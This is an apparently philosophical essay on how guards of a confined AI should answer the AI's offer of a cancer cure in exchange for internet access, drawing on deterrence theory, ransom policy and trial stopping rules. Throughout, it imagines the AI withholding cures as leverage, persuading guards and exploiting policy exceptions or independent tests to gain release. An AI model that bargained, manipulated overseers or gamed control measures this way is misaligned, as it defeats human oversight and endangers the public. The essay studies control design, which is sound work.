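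Lukas Finnveden, in *Being honest with AIs* (2025), suggested that developers reserve a particular phrase for statements they guarantee to be true, and never use it in a test that deceives a model. The same year, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish tried out a real deal with a Claude model. They gave it a way to object to its training, in some versions with money to spend as it wished, and they paid out what they had promised. The sums were small, but the payments were a start on a record of kept promises.

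Guards can bargain honestly. They can say at the outset that they will not open the connection, then offer only what they are entitled to give, such as a donation or a hearing before people with authority to review the confinement. If the AI still refuses, the guards lose the treatment, but they can make the next AI an offer with some hope that it will believe them.

### Unpaid work

If the AI has interests, guards who accept its discoveries and give nothing back may be exploiting it. It can't take its work elsewhere, and the people who benefit from the work also keep it from leaving. Even if the AI asks for nothing in return, that doesn't rule out exploitation, since a prisoner who offers to paint a mural for the governor may have felt he had little choice.

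The guards could pay the AI without releasing it, just as many prisons pay inmates for their work. If the guards can't tell whether the AI has interests, they could set aside a small share of what the drug earns and let an independent trustee decide later whether the AI should have it, and in what form. The trustee would have to control how the money was spent so that the AI couldn't use it to hire people outside or buy computers.

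None of this is a reason to keep the drug from patients. In 1951, doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks, a patient with cervical cancer, without her permission. The cells kept multiplying in laboratories long after she died, and researchers used them to test the polio vaccine. Hardly anyone thinks children should have gone without the vaccine until someone settled with her family. The family did have a claim, however, and in 2023 her estate settled with a company that had sold products made from her cells.

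## Committing in advance to refuse

A guard who waits for an offer before deciding how to answer it has to decide while patients' lives are at stake and a very capable AI is arguing with him. He could instead precommit to refusing, which means binding himself in advance to a choice he may later be tempted to change.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who made the idea famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, but bets someone $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Once the seller knows about the bet, she can't hope for $17,000, because at that price the buyer would lose more on the bet than he gained from the house. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him as a graduate student, while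 he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory.

Precommitment can deter an AI from making demands, because an AI that knows the guards will refuse gains nothing by asking. It can also protect the guards from being talked round. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A secret vow can protect a guard in a similar way, but an AI that doesn't know about it has no reason to change its behaviour. A bluff can deter an AI that believes it, though the guard remains open to persuasion.

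Conscientious guards are hard to bind with private penalties like the buyer's bet. A guard who would lose his savings by opening the connection might accept that loss to save 3 million lives. Removing the means of giving in is more effective, for example by keeping the AI in a building with no cable to the outside.

### When withholding a cure pays

Suppose release is worth 10 to the AI and withholding a cure costs it 1, perhaps because it mildly prefers that patients live. It bears that cost whether or not the guards give in. If they give in with probability r, withholding is worth 10r − 1 to the AI on average, and handing over the cure is worth 0. Withholding therefore pays only if

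10r − 1 > 0, or r > 0.1.

If the guards would give in three times out of ten, the AI gains 2 points on average by withholding the cure. If a commitment cuts that chance to one in twenty, withholding loses the AI half a point on average, so it does better to hand over the cure. The patients then get their treatment and the AI stays confined. The guards can commit to refusing the AI's demands and still accept what it offers without conditions.

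The commitment doesn't have to be perfect, but r has to cover everyone who could release the AI. If ten guards each have an independent 2% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 18%, and the AI gains by withholding. If each has a 1% chance, the combined chance is 9.6%, just low enough to deter withholding.

The AI's own estimate of r determines whether it is deterred. If it thinks the guards are more likely to give in than they are, it will withhold the cure, and patients will die because of the mistake. The guards therefore have reason to tell the AI about their commitment and show it evidence, such as plans of the building.

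Some AIs would withhold the cure even if guards had committed to refuse. Training may have left an AI with a fixed habit of bargaining, or the AI may lose nothing by withholding, in which case it benefits on average at any r above zero. Commitment doesn't deter these AIs, but it still prevents some releases. With 1,000 such AIs, reducing how often guards give in from 30% to 5% would cut the number released from 300 to 50, but it would also cut the number of cures patients receive from 300 to 50.

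Guards seldom know whether a commitment would deter their AI. Let s be the share of AIs that it would deter. Uncommitted guards obtain the cure in 30% of cases, assuming that every AI makes the demand and keeps its word. Committed guards obtain it from all the AIs they deter and from 5% of the rest, or s + 0.05(1 − s) of the total. That is more than 30% if s is above about 26%, in which case commitment helps patients even without counting the danger of release. If s is lower, commitment still protects everyone else, but patients are less likely to get the cure.

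### Whether a good guard can make the commitment

A failed commitment usually creates no new moral problem. If releasing the AI adds a 1% risk of extinction, the guards should refuse whether or not they have committed to refusing. The problem arises when the guards would do better to accept if they had not committed.

For the cure for a single common cancer, which would save 3 million people, the break-even risk was 0.037%. Suppose release adds a risk of only 0.01%, or 820,000 expected deaths. If the guards have made no commitment, the AI withholds the cure and they rightly release it, which saves an expected net 2.18 million lives. If they commit to refusing, and the commitment has a 95% chance of making the AI hand over the cure without being released, they save an expected 2.85 million lives, so committing is better. But in the other 5% of cases the AI withholds the cure anyway, and by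 keeping the commitment the guards then give up the expected net gain of 2.18 million lives.

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) examines a nuclear version of this problem. In it, a nation can probably prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would detect a bluff. Retaliating after an attack would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka assumes that the intention would very likely work, that the threatened harm is at most about as great as the harm it prevents, and that the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. The guard's position is less terrible, since keeping his commitment lets patients die but does not kill them.

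Most people believe it is wrong to intend to do something one knows to be wrong. Kavka thought deterrent intentions were an exception. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention has effects of its own on other people, and if it succeeds the act never happens. The guard may therefore be right to form an intention to refuse even though carrying it out would be wrong.

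A good guard may be unable to form the intention to refuse. He knows that if the AI held out, he would have conclusive reasons to give in. If he is rational and decent, he expects to act on those reasons, and he can't sincerely intend to do what he expects not to do. Pledging to refuse would only be an attempt to form the intention. An AI that knows he is a good man can also work out that he expects to give in.

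Kavka concluded that a good person might have to corrupt himself. The guard could spend a year among people who think patients' deaths unimportant, hoping to adopt their attitude, as a lazy student might enrol at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Kavka thought we would most admire someone who sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails, compared with someone who succeeds or someone who refuses to try and lets the disaster happen.

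A project could avoid corrupting anyone by recruiting guards who are already callous, and they would be harder to sway with a cure. But a guard who doesn't care about cancer patients may not care about the people a released AI would kill either, and he might be easier to bribe.

A building without a cable is a better solution, because a good guard can truthfully say that he can't open the connection, however much he wants to. Kavka mentioned a similar arrangement, in which a machine retaliates automatically. With no cable, the guards have to justify only their earlier decision to do without one. But if they learn that the AI is harmless, or is a person they have wrongly confined, they will need time to install a cable.

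### Whether to keep a commitment that has failed

If the guard can still give in, he has to decide whether his commitment is itself a reason to refuse. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, approached this question through Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By morning he will have either paid you or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that.

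Kavka thought it would be irrational to drink the toxin. If so, a rational person who knows this can't form the intention to drink it, and loses the million. Gauthier found this absurd. He thought that people whose lives go worse because they are rational must have the wrong idea of rationality, and that a rational person would form the intention and then drink.

In 1984 Gauthier applied the same reasoning to threats. He argued that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it is rational to act on it after deterrence has failed. On this view the guard should refuse, because his reasons for making the commitment are also his reasons for keeping it. David Lewis replied the same year in *Devil's bargains and the real world*. He agreed with Kavka that forming an intention today and acting on it tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. Lewis said that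 someone who does right today and stands ready to do wrong tomorrow is a mixture of good and evil, and that nobody needs a single verdict on him.

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about threats. He now held that it is rational to keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. So does keeping a farmer's promise to help with his neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own. Carrying out a single failed threat doesn't pass, because the person who made it gained nothing from it and would be worse off for carrying it out.

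However, Gauthier thought a failed threat could still be worth carrying out as part of a successful policy. Using the figures above, suppose the guards confine ten AIs one after another, each with a cure for a different cancer. If the guards never commit, they give in ten times and save a net 21.8 million lives on average. If they commit and nine of the AIs hand over their cures, they save 27 million, and Gauthier would let them refuse the tenth. If only seven handed over their cures, the guards would save 21 million, fewer than without the commitment, and he would tell them to give in.

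Gauthier excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could gain. If the tenth AI has a cure for all cancers that would save 30 million people, refusing it wipes out the benefit of the other nine, so guards who followed Gauthier would give in. An AI that understood this would bargain only with cures that would save very many people, so the commitment would fail when the most lives were at stake.

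Gauthier wrote about rationality and left morality aside. But the guards aim to save lives, and Lewis pointed out that when someone has a morally good and urgent aim, the rational way to pursue it is also the right way.

Derek Parfit thought that even the revised view gave past successes too much weight. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and the bomber can see that he has. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thought that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, and that the victim would be mad to refuse the coconut even if his disposition to ignore threats had once saved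 his life.

A guard who has committed to refusing is much like the threat-ignorer, except that patients die because of his stubbornness, rather than the guard himself. This makes keeping the commitment harder to defend, because a person may risk his own life to stay independent, but the patients never agreed to die so that the guard could keep his word.

### Wrongdoing without blame

Parfit's view implies that the guard acts wrongly if he refuses in the 0.01% case, but not that he deserves blame. In 1984 Parfit gave an example of what he called blameless wrongdoing. A mother, Clare, can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger much greater benefits, and she helps her child out of love. If we ought always to produce the best outcome, she acts wrongly. But the world would be worse if parents lacked such love, so it would have been wrong for her to get rid of it.

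A guard might defend himself in the same way. He trained himself to be unmoved by pleas because unmoved guards deter AIs from withholding cures, which usually saves lives. In this case, his training makes him refuse when he should accept. He can admit that the refusal was wrong but say that it came from a disposition he was right to acquire.

Parfit also considered a harder case, in which Clare saves her child and several strangers die. It might then have been better if she had not loved the child. Her defence is that she had no reason to expect such a choice, and that nobody can stop loving a child in the few minutes available. A guard who was warned that his commitment might fail can't claim the first excuse, though he can reply that the risk was worth taking. He can claim the second if his training went too deep for him to overcome in time, but not if he could have opened the connection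 after an hour's calm thought and chose not to.

So the guard should give in if the risk really is 0.01%, the commitment has failed, and no future case depends on it. Of these philosophers, only the early Gauthier would disagree. But this conclusion depends on the guard having estimated the risk correctly, and insulation is valuable because he may not have. Refusing would be right if there were even a one in 300 chance that the AI had misled him and the true risk was 10%.

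Philosophers of deterrence had little reason to discuss persuasion by an adversary, because the enemy in their examples doesn't talk to the person who must decide whether to retaliate. The guard made the commitment before hearing the AI's arguments. If nothing has changed since then except that the AI has been persuasive, that is a good reason to trust the earlier judgement. New evidence from another source, such as an independent laboratory's study of the AI, is a better reason to reconsider. A commitment could allow for such evidence, although the AI could try to exploit any exception.

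### Ransoms for hostages

Governments have faced a version of this problem for decades, because kidnappers also offer lives in return for a concession. In *Kidnapped*, Howard (2018) noted that the United Kingdom and the United States refuse to negotiate with terrorist groups that kidnap their citizens, while France and Germany have regularly paid. He thought philosophers had given the question no sustained attention, and he examined what a state's duty to protect its citizens implies about paying ransoms.

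That duty gives a government a strong reason to pay, since the hostage is a citizen in danger whom perhaps no one else can save. But the government also owes protection to its other citizens, and a ransom may encourage kidnappers to take some of them and may pay for weapons that kill others. The World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) bases its argument on both dangers. It puts the ransoms paid to such groups over the previous six years at $125 million, and concludes that paying probably causes more deaths than it prevents. Finkelstein's *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations* (2016) calls the wish to deter kidnapping understandable but the results of refusing to negotiate often tragic.

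The general American policy of making no concessions to hostage-takers began with President Nixon's answer to one question at a press conference. In March 1973, members of the group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Senator Robert Kennedy's killer. Asked about the demand, Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and murdered two Americans and a Belgian a few hours later. Jenkins (2018), in the RAND Corporation study *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, observes that the government never reviewed the alternatives to this policy.

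### Whether refusing deters kidnappers

The best statistical evidence for refusing is that concessions to terrorist kidnappers encourage more kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions and tracked the number of kidnappings in each. Their model allows for jumps in the underlying rate of kidnapping and estimates when they occurred. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

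*Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), an earlier study, had similar results. It found that past concessions did more to produce further kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did.

Jenkins, who has worked on hostage cases since the 1970s, doubts that the American policy deters anyone. Kidnappers took 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, an average of about eight a year. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s. He found no clear pattern, because there were so few cases and so much else was changing. Countries that refuse to pay also don't seem to lose fewer people to kidnappers. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* reached the same conclusion using a different count.

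| Country | Reputation | Kidnapped 1970–2016 (Jenkins) | Taken since 2001 (New America) | Share freed by jihadist groups (New America) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Refuses | 356 | 225 | 25% |
| United Kingdom | Refuses | 149 | 137 | 33% |
| France | Pays | 143 | 143 | 81% for the European Union |
| Germany | Pays | 108 | not given | 81% for the European Union |

Americans may travel more, or attract more hatred, than Germans do, so these totals don't show that refusing to pay fails to deter kidnappers. Todd Sandler, who co-wrote the 2016 study, expects Americans to be the main target whatever their government does. According to *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), he thinks many more would have been taken if the government had paid ransoms.

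The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Jenkins accepts that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it. A group that has just collected a ransom may well try again, while a group that has never dealt with Americans may not know their policy. The statistical studies also have a weakness, since a strong terrorist group in a lawless region can both win concessions and kidnap more people without the concessions causing the kidnappings. It is also hard to say who concedes, because a review of 20 countries described by Insight Threat Intel found large differences between what governments said about ransoms in public and what happened in private.

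Even if concessions encourage kidnapping, deterrence alone may not justify refusing. Suppose a country that refuses to pay has 100 citizens taken and gets 25 back, the same rate as the United States, so 75 are not freed. If paying raised the number taken by 87%, to 187, but 81% of them came home, about 36 would not be freed. On these figures, the country would lose fewer hostages by paying. The comparison is rough, because jihadist groups might kill Americans even if Washington paid. It also leaves out the suffering of the 87 extra captives and the people killed with weapons that ransoms buy. But it suggests the case against paying depends heavily on what kidnappers do with the money.

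Jenkins gives three reasons why a policy of refusal might not deter kidnappers: they may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon, which gave kidnappers good reason to doubt such a policy. Some kidnappers want publicity or an excuse for a murder, which they get whether or not anyone pays. In Argentina, guerrillas turned to companies when the government refused to give in, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

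Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers reduces kidnapping more than anything else does. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the FBI, but kidnapping for ransom is still rare there because the police usually catch the kidnappers and courts punish them severely.

### Laws against paying ransomware gangs

A legal ban is a stronger commitment than an announced policy, because an official who wants to pay has to break the law. In 2021, North Carolina banned its state and local public bodies from paying ransomware attackers, and Florida did the same in 2022. Australia has instead required larger businesses, since May 2025, to report any ransomware payment within 72 hours.

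UK government departments are already banned from paying ransoms, as Healthcare Management's *Government unveils proposals to protect hospitals from cybercrime* explains. In July 2025 the government set out plans to extend the ban to all public bodies and to operators of critical infrastructure. Nearly three quarters of those who answered its consultation supported this. Other businesses would have to tell the government before paying. The Home Office said the proposals, if they went ahead, would be the first specific measures against ransomware in UK law.

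The British plan would apply to the National Health Service, among other bodies. Hospitals have the strongest reason to pay, since patients may die while the computers are down, and criminals know this. The plan's supporters hope that criminals will leave hospitals alone once no hospital can pay. Kavka's problem arises if a gang attacks anyway, because the ban then requires managers to put patients at risk for the sake of other hospitals.

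Critics doubt that the ban would deter every attacker. In TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward*, negotiators from the security firm Sygnia say that some attackers want data or disruption rather than money, and that others might respond with more personal threats. Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time. Jenkins reports that these bans had little apparent effect, and warns that such laws may drive negotiations underground and turn victims' families into criminals.

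### One AI and many kidnappers

A government that refuses to pay for one hostage hopes to protect others, because many groups are watching and any of them might kidnap next. Guards with a single AI may have nobody else to deter. Once their AI has withheld the cure, refusing its demands can deter future bargaining only if the same AI has more cures to withhold or later AIs learn what happened. If later AIs do learn, the guards' position is closer to a government's, and Gauthier's argument about a successful policy applies to them.

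The American policy is hard to believe partly because families, companies and other governments may pay instead. A single project can avoid this problem. The Argentine guerrillas could turn to companies, but an AI that can talk only to its guards has no one else to turn to, so a few people who keep their word can bring r close to zero. And while a gang in the desert may never have heard of Nixon's press conference, the project's staff can explain their commitment to the AI directly.

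The guards can't use arrest, which works best against kidnappers, because the AI is already confined. They could still make withholding worse for the AI, perhaps by offering rewards that it loses if it bargains with a cure. If withholding set the AI back by 3 instead of 1, the AI would gain overall only when r was above 0.3. Threatening to hurt the AI would be much harder to justify if it can suffer.

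The concession is also different. A government that pays a ransom of a few million dollars may arm some militants, but it can refuse their next demand and keep fighting them. Guards who release an AI may never get another chance to refuse it anything, so they have less need for the argument that giving in encourages further demands, which has caused most of the dispute about kidnapping. If the danger of release is large, that danger is reason enough to refuse. If it is very small, a commitment that has already failed to deter this AI gives the guards only a weak reason to let the patients die.

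## Policies fixed before the offer, and their exceptions

A preset policy for handling offers can be worth following even if it has failed to deter the AI, because deterrence is not its main purpose. The policy is fixed before any offer is made and the guard on duty cannot change it, so the people who decide are not listening to the AI at the time. This may be useful even if the AI never hears of the policy.

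Suppose a policy forbids guards to open a connection in return for anything the AI provides. The AI then offers its cancer treatment, and the guard on duty calculates that opening the connection would save more lives than it would take. The policy still requires him to refuse. Philosophers disagree about whether a rule can settle what someone should do when he believes that breaking it would be better.

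### Judges and legislators

*Two Concepts of Rules*, an essay by the political philosopher John Rawls (1955), separates the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for a particular act within it. In Rawls's example, a legislator asks whether a law against robbery will benefit society, while a judge asks whether this man robbed the bank. The law may exist because of its good effects, but the judge has no general licence to decide each case by its effects.

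Promises work similarly. People make them so that others can plan, which would be impossible if everyone were free to reconsider their promises. Someone who breaks a promise therefore cannot excuse it by saying that breaking it was best on the whole. Rawls wrote that for someone who has promised, "weighing the case on its merits is not open to him". On this view, the people who set up the confinement are the legislators, and they may weigh lives against risks when they write the policy, but the guard may ask only whether the AI's offer falls under it.

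Rawls also suggested a way to test rules that give officials more freedom. Critics of utilitarianism had said that it would justify hanging an innocent man to deter a wave of crime. Rawls asked them to imagine the institution this would require, which he called "telishment". Its officials may frame an innocent person whenever they think society would benefit. Nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty, and everyone would fear being next. We can apply the same test to a project whose guards may release the AI whenever they think it would save lives. The AI would have to convince only one guard once, and people outside could never be sure that the confinement would last.

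This is a good argument against giving guards general discretion. It explains why "it was best on the whole" is a bad excuse for a guard, but not why the guard shouldn't resign on the spot and open the connection as a private citizen. A guard who opens the connection may have stopped acting as a guard, just as a chess player who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, but he still saves the patients. Rawls also conceded that a practice may allow the defence that keeping the rule would have had extremely severe consequences, and 3 million deaths would surely qualify.

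### Reasons a guard should not act on

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that rules, promises and orders involve what he called exclusionary reasons, or reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* retells Raz's example of Colin, who promises his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when choosing the boy's school. High fees are still a reason against a school, but Colin has promised not to decide on that basis.

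A policy that excludes a reason excludes it no matter how strong it is. Adams gives the example of a vegetarian, who gets no closer to having to eat a hamburger if the cook makes it tastier. Similarly, under a policy that excludes the AI's offers, a cure that would save 30 million people is no better a reason for opening the connection than one that would save 3 million, so the AI can't get the connection opened by offering more.

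The reasons a policy excludes still matter. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, imagines someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and then hears that a neighbour is giving a delightful brunch. He may have most reason to go to the brunch, but he shouldn't break his promise for the sake of the brunch. Raz thought this explained why people who rightly follow a rule can still regret doing so, like a judge who must impose a minimum sentence on someone who deserves leniency. Likewise, the guards' policy doesn't make the patients' lives any less important.

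Reasons that the rule doesn't exclude can still defeat it. In Heuer's example, the promise of lunch may give way if an elderly relative urgently needs help. Similarly, a policy that excludes everything the AI offers can still allow a fire in the building to count as a reason to break it. Whoever writes the policy must therefore decide which reasons to exclude, and Raz's theory doesn't settle whether they may exclude one as weighty as saving millions of lives.

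It is also unclear what the guard should do with an argument he has already heard. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, separates three things that an exclusionary reason might rule out: acting on a consideration, thinking about it, and reopening the question that a decision has settled. He argues that a sound decision rules out acting on the consideration and reopening the question, but still allows thinking about the consideration. The guard could then go over the AI's argument in his head, as long as he didn't reopen the question of the connection. Many people would find that difficult if the argument was good and real patients needed the cure.

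Adams objects that we can't choose which of our reasons move us, so a guard can't decide to be unmoved by dying patients. He prefers to treat exclusion as disqualification, and compares it with the American rule on illegally obtained evidence. Even if a confession is reliable, the jury can't use it if the police obtained it illegally. This version is easier for a guard to follow because it doesn't require him to change his feelings. He may be heartbroken about the patients, but their need still doesn't count as a ground for opening the connection.

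### Rule worship and the fallible navigator

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1956) thought it irrational to keep a rule when one knows that breaking it would be better. He imagined a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases, and a case where we have worked out the consequences, trust our working, and find that it belongs to the other 1%. He called obeying the rule in such a case "superstitious rule-worship". He compared the rule to a sailors' almanac that is right 99% of the time. A navigator who has calculated the ship's position directly and is sure of the result would be foolish to steer by the almanac instead.

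The charge applies only to a navigator who is sure of his calculation. Smart accepted that a navigator who might well have miscalculated could reasonably stick to the almanac. He also thought that an unhappy husband deciding whether to divorce would probably do better to trust common morality, since he would exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children.

A guard should prefer his own calculation to a good rule only if the calculation is very accurate. Suppose refusing is right for 990 offers out of 1,000, and the guard reaches the wrong answer 5% of the time. He will correctly favour opening the connection in nine or ten of the ten exceptional cases, and wrongly favour it in about 50 of the others. When his calculation goes against the rule, he is right only about one time in six. He would need an error rate below 1% to be right more often than not. These figures assume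 his mistakes are random, but an AI that wants to be free will try to make him err on the side of opening.

So a guard can keep the rule for a reason that Smart would accept, but that reason doesn't apply when the calculation is easy. If the AI wanted only a game of chess in exchange for a medical treatment, a guard who refused by citing a ban on all bargains would deserve Smart's criticism. A policy therefore has to be narrow enough to leave such cases out, or include exceptions for them.

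### Hooker's disaster clause

Brad Hooker is a leading defender of rule-consequentialism, which, like rule utilitarianism, judges acts by the rules with the best expected results. Critics call its followers rule-worshippers who would keep a promise even if doing so led to disaster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, rule-consequentialists answer that the best set of rules includes one that requires people to prevent disaster, even if they must break other rules to do so. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ideal Code, Real World*, a review of Hooker's book, gives the example of lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is.

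The clause applies only when much more is at stake on one side than on the other, so it does not allow people to weigh every case. How much more depends on the rule. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, points out that saving one life justifies breaking a promise but not cutting off somebody else's legs. Hooker himself counts a single death as a disaster when the rule is that a soldier must not desert his post.

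A guard is much like that soldier. If one death can justify leaving a post, a million preventable deaths can too, so the clause allows the release that the rule was meant to prevent. The guards can't solve this by choosing a higher number, because the AI can save its bargaining for a cure that would prevent more deaths than that, as it could against guards who followed Gauthier.

Hooker could reply that releasing the AI may also be a disaster. The threshold for breaking a rule varies with the rule, and it could be far higher for the AI's guards than for soldiers, because releasing the AI might kill everyone. That is correct, but a guard who applies this threshold must estimate how dangerous the AI is while the AI argues that the danger is tiny, and the policy was supposed to spare him from having to do that.

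The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2023 revision, gives a reason to keep exceptions of any kind few. If a rule against stealing has many exceptions, people who would gain by stealing will too easily persuade themselves that one applies. A guard faces something worse than ordinary temptation, because a very capable AI can persuade him that an exception applies.

Vagueness, too, is more dangerous for guards than for other people. Woollard discusses a demon who will torture some number of Londoners for a year unless John harms Harriet. She doubts that the best moral rules would fix exactly how many Londoners must be threatened before John may harm her, since nobody could learn a code with a precise figure for every rule and every harm. She counts this vagueness in Hooker's favour. She is probably right about everyday morality, but an AI can argue about every borderline case, and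 a guard alone at two in the morning is a poor judge of such cases.

### Exceptions that depend on where the evidence came from

A policy could instead allow an exception only if it rests entirely on evidence that did not come through the AI. It could also let people change the rule only on a set timetable and while they are off duty.

An independent laboratory's finding that the AI is harmless would then count, as it would for a guard reconsidering a commitment. A long, moving letter from the AI wouldn't count, nor would its own proof that its aims are good. The treatment is a less obvious case. A hospital's confirmation that the drug works is independent evidence, but only about the drug. The policy must therefore require independent evidence about the danger of releasing the AI. Otherwise any genuine cure would satisfy the exception once a hospital had tested it, which would in effect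 restore the disaster clause.

An AI can also influence evidence gathered outside its confinement. After months of conversation, a guard might ask a laboratory to run a particular test that the AI knows it will pass. American courts face a similar problem when police use illegally seized evidence to find more evidence. Since 1920 they have excluded much of this later evidence, known as the fruit of the poisonous tree, as well as the seized evidence itself. Under the strictest form of this rule, a project would ignore every inquiry that the AI had prompted. Under a looser form, the AI's words could prompt an investigation, but the investigators would have to design their own tests and report every result.

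On the earlier figures, a cure for all cancers would save about 6 million lives a year. If opening the connection is in fact right, waiting three months for the next review under the timetable would mean about 1.5 million more deaths. The wait is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.02 percentage points. A calm review could easily do that when the risk is a few per cent, but not when it is one in a million, because the entire risk is then smaller than the reduction needed. A project might also allow a special meeting in an emergency, such as a new epidemic, provided that the evidence for the emergency comes from doctors, not the AI.

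### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Doctors who test drugs already let people die under rules fixed in advance. In a randomised trial, they assign patients by chance to receive either the drug or a placebo. If the drug looks promising after a few months, it is painful to keep withholding it from the placebo group, some of whom may die before the trial ends.

Early results are often misleading, however. In 1969, Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated what happens if researchers check their results repeatedly and stop as soon as a drug appears to work. With one check at the usual standard, a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective. With five checks, the chance is about 14%. A guard who reconsiders his refusal after every conversation has the same problem. If each conversation has a 1% chance of wrongly persuading him, there is a 63% chance that he will be wrongly persuaded at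 least once in 100 conversations.

Researchers therefore fix a stopping rule before the trial begins. A rule that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979 requires very strong evidence at first and less as the trial goes on. If the results are checked five times, the trial can stop at the first check only if a useless drug would produce a result that strong no more than about five times in a million. By the last check, the threshold is close to the usual 5%. An independent committee reviews the results, while the doctors treating the patients don't know who is getting the drug.

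The best-known trial to be stopped early is probably the first large trial of AZT, a drug against AIDS, in 1986. Margaret Fischl and colleagues reported it the following year in *The Efficacy of Azidothymidine (AZT) in the Treatment of Patients with AIDS and AIDS-Related Complex*. They gave the drug to 145 patients and a placebo to 137, and planned to treat each patient for 24 weeks. By September, 19 patients on the placebo and one on AZT had died. Forty-five placebo patients and 24 AZT patients had developed serious infections of the kind that AIDS allows. The independent committee ended the placebo treatment when only 27 patients had completed the 24 weeks, and the surviving placebo patients were offered AZT. American regulators approved the drug in March 1987.

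If the control patients had died at the same rate as those on AZT, one of them would have died instead of 19. The trial's design therefore led to about 18 deaths, but few people think the doctors murdered those patients. Without a control group, nobody could have known so quickly that the drug worked, and many more patients would have waited for it. Stopping the trial early also left questions open. The Concorde trial, which reported in 1994, followed 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Of those who started AZT at once, 92% were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those who waited until they needed it.

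As in a trial, people fix the guards' policy while they are calm, and others who are not at the bedside can end it. But unlike the AZT doctors, who didn't know whether their drug worked, the guards have no doubt about the cancer treatment. They don't know whether release is safe, and they can't test that by releasing the AI into half the world, the way a trial gives a drug to half its patients. The trial patients had also agreed to take part, while the cancer patients haven't agreed to the guards' policy. And the guards have to consider that the AI may be trying to persuade them, a concern that a committee reviewing the deaths in a trial doesn't have about a drug.

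### Questions published in advance

Another policy restricts what the guards may ask. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that the people in charge of an oracle publish the questions for it in advance and put them to a vote. A guard then reads the next question on the list and records the answer. He has no authority to ask follow-up questions, and therefore none to negotiate.

If asked how to treat a certain cancer, the AI can still reply that it will explain once it has an internet connection. The policy could require the guard to treat this as a blank answer and go on to the next question. A vote would also give some say to the people who bear the risk, as Häggström thought developers should before gambling with everyone's lives.

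Much of an oracle's value may lie in answers that nobody expected, and this policy delays follow-up questions. A chemist who reads that a molecule fails because of one enzyme will want to ask about the enzyme straight away, but she must wait for the next list. Voters may also choose questions about famous diseases over obscure ones that the AI could solve more easily. And if the AI could read the published list, it would learn what people most want, which would help it decide what to bargain with.

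### Good's theorem and the value of listening

All these policies tell a guard to disregard things that may be true, and there is a well-known proof that an ideal reasoner should never do so. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good compared choosing an act now with first making an observation that costs nothing. If U is the value of an outcome and P a probability, then

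value of choosing now = the highest, over all acts, of Σ P(state) × U(act, state)

value of looking first = Σ P(result) × [the highest, over all acts, of Σ P(state | result) × U(act, state)].

Someone who looks at the evidence before deciding can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, so on average she loses nothing by looking, and she gains if some result would rightly change her mind. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

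By this argument, a guard who stops listening to the AI loses something valuable, but the theorem holds only under certain conditions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its general conclusion clearly false and examines the proof's assumptions. The observation must be free, and making it must not itself affect how well the acts turn out. The reasoner must also revise her probabilities correctly whatever she learns. Guards are most likely to fail this last condition, especially if someone with an interest in their decision has selected the evidence.

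#### Ten checks, with only the passes reported

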